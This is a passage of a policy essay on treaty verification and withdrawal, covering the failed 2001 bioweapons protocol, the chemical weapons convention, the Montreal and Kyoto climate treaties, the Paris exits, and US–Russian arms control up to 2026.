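On 23 and 24 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks spoke in favour of completing the negotiations on the basis of Tóth's text. The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support it, even with changes. The State Department published his full statement (International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001)).

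Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of sites capable of weapons work, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare an almost random part of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. For example, if a country had 10,000 such sites, declared 100 and received seven visits a year, an illegal laboratory among the declared sites would have a 7 percent chance of a visit each year, and a government trying to hide one would not declare it. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley thought were the least likely to cheat.

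He also worried about defence secrets, because the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks. An enemy could learn from a full declaration which diseases the United States was preparing for, but if declarations were only partial, a country that was cheating could keep its own work in the categories nobody had to declare.

Inspections posed a similar problem for business secrets. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and its layout may reveal why it's cheaper to run than a competitor's. Managed access could let a company hide this information, but Mahley argued that a company that kept covering up equipment would look guilty and could end up revealing secrets to clear its name.

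Mahley also complained that several other governments wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinate controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. He called any such weakening of existing tools "flatly unacceptable". He added that parts of the text broke conditions the Senate would insist on, so the United States probably could not have joined even if the administration had supported the protocol.

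The talks collapsed that summer after Washington announced its rejection of the protocol, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. They might have failed anyway, because some governments were refusing to accept any text until their other demands were met.

### How much was lobbying?

PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group, accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected breaches, but objected to visits to companies that nobody had accused of anything. Part of the reason was trade secrets, which are harder to protect in biology. A company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, which anyone with a few living cells can copy.

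An earlier visit had also made companies more suspicious of inspections. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Russian officials toured a Pfizer facility in 1994, and the State Department handled the visit poorly. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the industry's trade groups also thought visits scheduled well in advance were useless, since staff could flush the equipment with bleach before anyone arrived.

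Mahley repeated enough of these points to suggest that the companies had influenced him. But if the companies had been making the decision, they would probably have accepted a protocol with declarations and challenge investigations but no random visits, and the administration didn't want that either. Mahley said his government had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful information.

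The industry probably had more effect earlier, through the rules on managed access. American negotiators pushed for strong protections, which weakened the visits, and that weakness then became a reason to reject the protocol. Mahley himself acknowledged that the text contained "a number of elements the United States has demanded".

Verifying a ban on biological weapons was a serious technical problem, though. Somebody has to manufacture every kilogram of a chemical weapon from other chemicals, whereas bacteria copy themselves. With unlimited food and a doubling time of 30 minutes, one cell would become about 280 trillion (2^48) in a day. Food always runs out first, but a government could still keep one frozen vial, destroy everything else before an inspection and grow a new stock within weeks. Vaccine makers and brewers also use the same kinds of tank needed to grow bacteria for weapons.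 When GAO testified in 2000 about how a protocol might affect American companies, the industries under discussion included brewing.

In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that a Pentagon team had bought ordinary commercial equipment, set up a small germ plant in Nevada and produced about a kilogram of a harmless relative of anthrax. The newspaper also reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The Nevada plant supports Mahley's claim that a small programme would be very hard to find. Some lawyers thought that building a bomb like the CIA's came close to breaking the convention, which suggests a less flattering reason for keeping inspectors out.

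The best evidence that inspectors can find a biological weapons programme comes from Iraq. UN inspectors visited its main anthrax factory in 1991, and Iraqi officials told them that it made animal feed. By 1995 the inspectors had disproved this, partly by tracing about 39 tonnes of imported growth medium (food for bacteria), far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. But this took four years, and the inspectors had powers that Iraq had accepted only after losing a war.

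The difficulty of checking compliance explains more of the American refusal than the lobbying does, but it doesn't explain why the United States abandoned the talks instead of asking for a smaller protocol based on investigations. The Bush administration also rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate in 2001 and gave notice that it was leaving the treaty limiting missile defences. Mahley denied that his government disliked multilateral agreements, but this pattern makes his denial hard to believe.

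### Chemical attacks since 1997

The chemical convention has worked much better for large stockpiles that governments declared than for what they left undeclared. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of it by July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its share.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but not everything it had. International investigators later found the Syrian government responsible for further chemical attacks, including one with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

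In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blames the Russian state, which denies involvement. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)).

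A perfume bottle of Novichok is enough for an assassination, and a laboratory could make that much without causing a noticeable discrepancy in any chemical plant's records. At that scale, chemical weapons are nearly as hard to monitor as biological ones. Chemical weapons are easier to monitor when they are meant to kill thousands of soldiers or civilians, because that takes much larger amounts.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though opponents in 1997 spent much of their effort on the danger of such inspections and supporters counted on them as a deterrent. Syria and Russia look like the cases negotiators designed them for, but a government that requested one would have to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country would claim it had been cleared, and it could demand an inspection in return.

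### Biological talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not return to verification in earnest until 2022, when they set up a working group with a mandate to develop measures "including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group missed its chance to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to Richard Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025).

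The annual meeting of members followed a few days later and lasted one day, because Russia's objections limited it to procedural matters (CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025)). The United States used the occasion to host an event on President Trump's proposal to use AI to help verify compliance with the convention, though many details were still unsettled.

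By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, at least provisionally (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because agreement on any paragraph lapses if members don't accept the whole report. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also questioned the term "legally-binding" during the August session, although it had accepted the group's mandate in 2022.

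The report also wouldn't create any inspections. It would set up another group on verification, and in August delegates were still negotiating what that group could discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, a Dutch proposal listed prohibited activities, germs and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The dispute over export controls that angered Mahley in 2001 continues, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) includes it among the most deeply contested issues.

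The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without a deal the process could collapse and return members to where they were in 2021.

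## The ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol

In March 1988 the US Senate voted 83–0 for the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 to warn President Clinton against the sort of climate treaty that governments adopted in Kyoto that December. Both treaties required industrial countries to cut gases that spread through the whole atmosphere, and both made allowances for poorer countries. The ozone treaty was expected to bring the United States large benefits at low cost, while Kyoto looked expensive. American industry also mostly backed the ozone treaty and mostly fought the climate one, so the contrast fits both the lobbying explanation and one based on national cost. Telling the two apart requires looking at who moved first. Verification hardly came up in either debate, since both treaties rely mostly on data that governments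 report themselves.

### How DuPont changed its mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, dismissed the idea before a Senate panel as "purely speculative", according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of these sprays.

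That left refrigeration, air conditioning and industrial uses. DuPont knew of possible substitutes, but customers had little reason to switch while CFCs were cheap. In a position statement, DuPont (1986) complained that neither the market nor regulation gave companies an incentive to develop substitutes, and estimated that with such an incentive they could be on sale in about five years. A ban in one country would have left foreign producers free to sell CFCs everywhere else, so DuPont had a commercial reason to want an international limit, and it endorsed one in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that a treaty offered DuPont better markets. They also attribute DuPont's change of position to the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and the threat of new American rules.

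DuPont's support had limits. It wanted a freeze on CFC emissions, whereas the Senate voted 80–2 in 1987 to ask for a cut of at least half and eventual near-elimination. The treaty adopted that September required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators in a letter, quoted in Greenpeace's critical history *Du Pont*, that the science did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Senate approved the treaty ten days later. DuPont announced a phase-out later that month, after a scientific panel organised by NASA had linked CFCs to ozone loss worldwide. One of its executives soon urged all nations to ratify faster (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*).

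The American government moved before DuPont, the country's largest CFC producer, at nearly every step, although DuPont's change of position removed an opponent that might have found allies in the Senate. In Britain, by contrast, according to Sunstein, Imperial Chemical Industries strongly influenced the government, which resisted deep cuts until the company saw money in substitutes. Ozone loss also put British people at risk of skin cancer, so the industry seems to have delayed a treaty that was in the national interest, for a few years.

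### Trade limits, payments and tighter schedules

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's consumption of CFCs as well as its production. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its target by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals.

The treaty also bars parties from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside it. If the parties make up 80 percent of the world market for refrigerators, a manufacturer still using CFCs in a non-party country can sell only to the other 20 percent, and that market shrinks whenever another country joins. The economist Scott Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the parties never had to carry out this threat. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but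 experts advised that this was not feasible.

India and China reasonably objected to the treaty because countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs. The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but neither India nor China joined until a 1990 amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones to switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, which was little compared with what they expected to gain. The Soviet Union had joined in 1988, after negotiators let it count factories it was already building.

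The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without a new round of ratifications. Under the 1987 text, a two-thirds majority could bind every party to the change if its members accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. President Reagan had refused the Law of the Sea Convention partly because a majority could change the mining rules without American consent, yet he ratified the ozone treaty and called it "an important milestone". He probably accepted majority voting here because the United States wanted faster cuts than most other governments, and so expected the rule to bind Europe more than itself. By 1998 the parties had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times. It has halted 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives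 and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### The Senate's two conditions

The United States was the first industrial country to ratify the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which has no binding limits on emissions because American negotiators resisted them. In 1995 the convention's members, including the United States, agreed to negotiate limits for industrial countries only.

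The Senate responded with a non-binding resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* summarises its terms. The United States should not sign any climate agreement that would:

- set new limits for industrial countries, unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period
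- seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution also demanded a detailed estimate of the costs before any treaty came to the Senate. It passed 95–0 on 25 July 1997.

Senators had not insisted on the condition about developing countries in 1988, when they approved the ozone treaty, which gave China and India ten extra years to comply. Climate was different because China's emissions were already large and growing fast. Exempting China would make an American cut less useful, and some factories might move there to avoid the limits. But senators could vote for the resolution and still hope for a climate treaty that included China. John Kerry, who wanted action on climate change, voted for the resolution.

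Most senators thought the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 met neither condition. It required the United States to bring its emissions 7 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–12, with cuts of 8 percent for the European Union and 6 percent for Japan. It set no limits for developing countries. Several other targets were easier than they looked. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and economic collapse had already reduced its emissions by about 30 percent, so it could sell the surplus as permits. Germany's emissions had already fallen by 10 percent since 1990, largely because East German industry had collapsed.

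Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but promised Congress not to seek ratification without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. Clinton never secured that participation, so he never submitted the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in Montreal, later wrote that people on both sides of the Atlantic had known in 1997 that the United States could not join Kyoto as drafted. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, and the protocol entered into force without the United States in 2005.

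### The campaign against Kyoto

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group formed in 1989, represented oil, coal, car and electricity companies. It questioned the science and warned about the cost of cutting emissions. In September 1997 the coalition and allied trade groups began a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". DuPont left the coalition that year.

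The advertisements came too late to explain the 95–0 vote in July, and their slogan repeated the Senate's complaint about developing countries. The coalition had been lobbying for eight years by then, so it may well have influenced senators earlier. There is better evidence that it influenced Bush. State Department briefing notes from June 2001 advised an official to tell the coalition that the president had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. But by then the treaty had no chance in the Senate.

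### What the two treaties would have cost

Sunstein argues that both results follow from what the United States expected to gain and lose. His figures for Montreal come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and those for Kyoto from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
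|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if the United States acted alone | 1,352 | −325 |

The EPA expected about $170 of benefit for every dollar spent on protecting the ozone layer, mostly because the treaty would prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Kyoto's return was about 4 cents per dollar. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it didn't limit emissions from developing countries and required little of most others.

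On these numbers, the Senate would have approved Montreal and rejected Kyoto even without lobbying. The estimates for Kyoto would have to be badly wrong to change that. If countries could trade emission permits worldwide, the American cost would fall to $91 billion, still more than seven times the benefit. Guzman (2009), in *Climate Change and U.S. Interests*, argues that such estimates leave out the effects on the United States of disease, migration and economic damage abroad. But even if climate change were five times as harmful as Nordhaus and Boyer thought, and Kyoto's benefits rose in proportion, the benefits would be only $60 billion, still less than the cost. Guzman's argument therefore supports a stronger treaty more than it supports Kyoto.

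Economists disagreed about whether Kyoto was a good bargain for the world. Barrett (1998) concluded in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply. But a treaty that benefits the world can still be a loss for the United States, whose Senate must approve it.

The more serious objection to Sunstein's account is that companies helped to create the beliefs about cost that he uses to explain the outcome. Nordhaus and Boyer published their figures in 2000, so senators could not have read them in 1997. The senators had no official estimate either. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) for the day of the vote, the Republican politician Jack Kemp complained that the administration had been promising its economic model for more than a year. Senators had to rely on a rough sense of the costs, and industry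 had spent years telling them the costs would be high.

The cost estimates that followed varied enormously. The Clinton administration put the cost at $70 to $110 a year for the average household by 2010. An industry-funded study put it at $2,700, along with 2.4 million lost jobs. Sunstein considers the industry's figures "wildly inflated" but notes that they received wide publicity. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, reported estimates from 0.1 percent to over 4 percent of national output. Much of the difference depended on whether American companies could buy permits abroad, so a lobbyist could get an alarming estimate from a respectable model by assuming they couldn't.

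Companies influenced the ozone figures too. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues that companies' control of the technology gave them a central role in ozone politics. Only the producers knew how quickly they could make substitutes and at what price, so the low estimate of $21 billion partly reflected their progress in developing them. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that national totals are a limited guide to what American politicians do. For example, a small average loss could include a disaster for West Virginia's miners, whose senator wrote the resolution.

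Even so, the cost to the United States explains the Kyoto result better than lobbying does. Blocking a treaty takes only 34 senators, but 95 voted for the resolution, including many from states with little coal or oil. Companies probably made senators more afraid of the cost, but independent economists also found that Kyoto's costs to the country would exceed its benefits.

### Why Kyoto could not hold its members

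Barrett's 2008 article starts from the incentives a treaty creates. A climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and still require large cuts. Meeting one of these requirements tends to make another harder to meet. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded more generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests before they would ratify. The extra credit got both countries to join but reduced what the treaty achieved.

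Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was also easy to escape. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to join the next agreement unless it got a limit loose enough to absorb the penalty. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving the protocol.

Kyoto could not easily have fixed this by copying Montreal's trade limits. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they cannot tell by inspecting a steel bar whether the plant that made it used coal or hydropower. Nearly every product involves some emissions, so a trade ban strong enough to force countries to join could start a trade war. Because the ban would also hurt the countries imposing it, their threat to use it would be less believable. Barrett suggested breaking the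 problem up and controlling some industrial gases through a separate treaty modelled on Montreal.

### The Kigali Amendment

Governments later did almost exactly this with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and Kyoto had counted them toward the same limits as carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by at least 80 percent over about three decades. Developing countries got later deadlines and help from the Multilateral Fund. From 2033, parties may not trade HFCs with countries that have not accepted the amendment.

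Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, had invested in the next generation of refrigerants. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers also supported the amendment. On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. If six supporters had switched sides, it would have failed. Senators also voted 96–0 to declare that China is not a developing country, but this time China's easier terms did not stop them from approving the amendment. China and Russia had already accepted it.

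The Senate had thus approved binding limits on a greenhouse gas that Kyoto also covered. Industry support probably won the deciding votes, since a treaty that helps slow climate change would otherwise have struggled to win 21 Republicans. Joining also added little cost, because Congress had already ordered similar cuts in a 2020 law, and it protected American companies' access to foreign markets.

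### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided a Senate vote. Each country sets its own emissions target and must report its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. On the last day of the talks, American officials noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and they had it changed to "should". A binding target would have strengthened the case that the agreement needed the Senate's consent. President Obama joined by executive action in September 2016.

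The next president could leave the Paris Agreement in the same way, and Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that he would. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The United States is the only country to have left the agreement (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026). Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside it, while China and Russia remain parties.

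The direct effect of the American withdrawal on the climate is hard to separate from the effect of American policy at home. Borenstein (2026) reported in *UN projections say world is losing ground* that the UN's October estimate of warming by 2100 if countries keep their promises was 2.6°C, about 0.1°C higher than a year earlier. The UN attributed the increase partly to the withdrawal and partly to revised figures for past emissions.

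Trump is also taking the United States out of the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate did approve. No other country has announced that it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 and will make returning to the Paris Agreement harder, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote or would need a new one. At the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said her party's midterm gains were a chance to start preparing a return to Paris. She expected broader American leadership on climate to wait for a Democratic administration in 2029 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)).

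## Arms treaties that major powers ratified and later left

The United States has joined and later left arms treaties as well as the climate treaties. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988, the Open Skies Treaty in 1993 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. None of the four binds the United States or Russia today.

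| Treaty | What it required | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972 | No nationwide missile defence; two sites with 100 interceptors each, later cut to one site | Satellites and other remote sensors | The United States left in June 2002, citing missile threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states |
| INF, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchanges, satellites, and inspections until 2001 | The United States left in August 2019, citing a banned Russian missile |
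| Open Skies, 1992 | Members must let others fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory | The flights themselves | The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian limits on flights; Russia left in December 2021, citing the American exit |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Data exchanges, satellites and 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended it in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine; it expired in February 2026 |

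### Missile defence becomes worth having

The ABM Treaty rested on the argument that missile defences could make both superpowers less safe. If one could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, each might also fear that its rival would strike first and then use its defences to stop the weakened reply. Neither side gave up much by accepting the limits, because the interceptors of the time worked badly. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months.

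The United States stayed in the treaty despite a serious Soviet breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence looked useful. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and American interceptors had begun to hit targets in tests. When President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, he said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026).

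Bush gave up the treaty mostly to allow defences that had not yet been built. The United States has since installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. That is fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at a single site, but they are meant to protect the whole country, which the treaty forbade. Golden Dome, the system President Trump announced in 2025, is also meant to protect the whole country and would put interceptors in orbit.

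Russia's immediate reaction was mild. The day after the American exit, it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. In 2018, however, President Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as a response to American missile defences.

### The INF Treaty's inspections

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, both nuclear and conventional. Its text, published as the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), gave each side three years to destroy its intermediate-range missiles and 18 months to destroy its shorter-range ones. Ships and aircraft could still carry weapons of the same range.

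The checks were far more intrusive than in 1972. Each side listed every missile and launcher it had and its location, and updated the list every six months. Inspectors counted the missiles at the listed sites and watched the other side destroy them. American inspectors also lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

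Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

One problem was that the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads with detectors. This let them check whether a missile was banned without dismantling it.

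### Russia's 9M729 and China's missiles

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. According to American intelligence, Russia began flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The treaty let both sides test sea-based missiles from fixed launchers on land. American officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests let Russia develop a banned missile, although each could look legal on its own.

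The United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014. Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed and later denied testing it to a forbidden range, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). Russia also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729. American officials refused because they could not determine its range by looking at it. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

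China had never been a party to the INF Treaty, and it had deployed thousands of land-based missiles in the range the treaty banned. Trump cited both China and Russia's breach when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. Some analysts replied that the United States did not need to copy China's missiles because it could put its own on ships and aircraft, and that it had few places on land within range of China. Supporters of land-based missiles answered that mobile launchers were cheaper than ships and aircraft and harder to destroy.

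Russia had made much the same complaint in February 2007, when Putin said the treaty no longer served Russia's interests because several Asian countries outside it were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have. Later that year, Russia and the United States jointly invited other governments to accept the ban, but none did.

The United States officially cited only Russia's breach as its reason for leaving, but it had known of the breach for at least four years before it gave notice. The breach made leaving easy to justify, and NATO's members publicly supported the American finding. China's missiles gave Washington a reason not to try very hard to save the treaty. They may also help explain Russia's breach, since a government that wants a banned weapon for use against countries outside the treaty can either leave openly or cheat.

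### Disputes over observation flights

The Open Skies Treaty let any of its 34 members fly over another at short notice and take pictures with cameras that both sides had checked. Other members could buy copies. The treaty did not limit weapons. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near two breakaway regions of Georgia. These restrictions violated the treaty, but they affected a small part of Russia, and most of America's allies wanted the United States to stay. The United States had better pictures from its own satellites, so it lost less than they did when it left.

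Russia could then no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still photograph Russia. Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing not to pass their pictures to the United States, did not get the guarantees it wanted, and left the treaty.

### The supreme-interests clause

Most nuclear arms treaties have a "supreme interests" withdrawal clause like the test ban's. The "extraordinary events" that justify leaving must relate to the treaty's subject, and the departing party usually has to say what they were. The notice period was six months for the ABM and INF treaties and three months for New START. These periods are short by general standards. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which a four-month notice period was at the 28th percentile for length.

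A government that wants to leave a treaty decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. Others can dispute its reasons, as many did when North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their objections did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

In the United States, leaving a treaty is also much easier than joining one. Bush did not ask the Senate before he withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Thirty-two members of the House sued him, and a federal judge dismissed the case. A 2019 law required the president to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, but the Trump administration gave notice without waiting. Russian presidents do send withdrawals to parliament, as Putin did with the test ban, but parliament has not blocked them.

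A notice period gives other states time to talk or prepare, but it offers little protection if the departing state has already prepared. The INF Treaty banned producing and flight-testing missiles but not designing them, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after leaving. Russia had already fielded the 9M729. Longer notice has the same weakness, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 showed. The treaty limited battleships and required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934 and spent the time designing the largest battleships ever built.

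### The end of New START

New START limited the long-range weapons that the United States and Russia could use against each other. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each warhead on a deployed missile counted individually, but a bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry many bombs or missiles. The true totals could therefore exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550.

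Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts had to declare the number on every deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10).

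Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia's suspension of the treaty then removed most of the evidence of compliance, because Russia stopped sending data and the United States responded by withholding its own. Russia said it would still respect the limits. The State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024, but it could not rule out a small excess. Russia had declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, only 76 below the limit.

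New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump said he wanted a better one. His officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China.

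American officials argue that China's rapid build-up has made limits agreed with Russia alone obsolete, because the United States now has to deter both countries. China answers that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that those two countries should cut first. Both descriptions of China's arsenal are accurate, but the American argument depends mostly on how far the build-up will go.

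Nothing has replaced New START's limits. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would observe them as long as the United States did. By August a source had told Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with it. In a modest sign of movement, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump said that morning that China had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping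 its build-up, so the demand may only have moved into private talks.

### The landmine ban on Russia's border

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them or touches a wire. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and report on their progress, but they face no routine inspections. About 160 countries belong, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The United States had asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines help defend South Korea, but the other negotiators refused.

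Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said the military threat had grown since it invaded Ukraine. Lithuania's parliament voted 107–0 to leave and Finland's 157–18. A withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war, so Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no provision for suspension.

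The landmine ban barely weakens Portugal's defence, because nobody is likely to invade it on foot. A country next to Russia gives up a cheap way of slowing an attack, while the likely attacker keeps it. Finland accepted this disadvantage when it joined in 2012, and destroyed about a million mines. It now considers the danger greater, although the convention's text has not changed. Lithuania also left the ban on cluster munitions, which Russia has not joined either. None of the five countries that left the landmine ban has moved to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Russia has joined.

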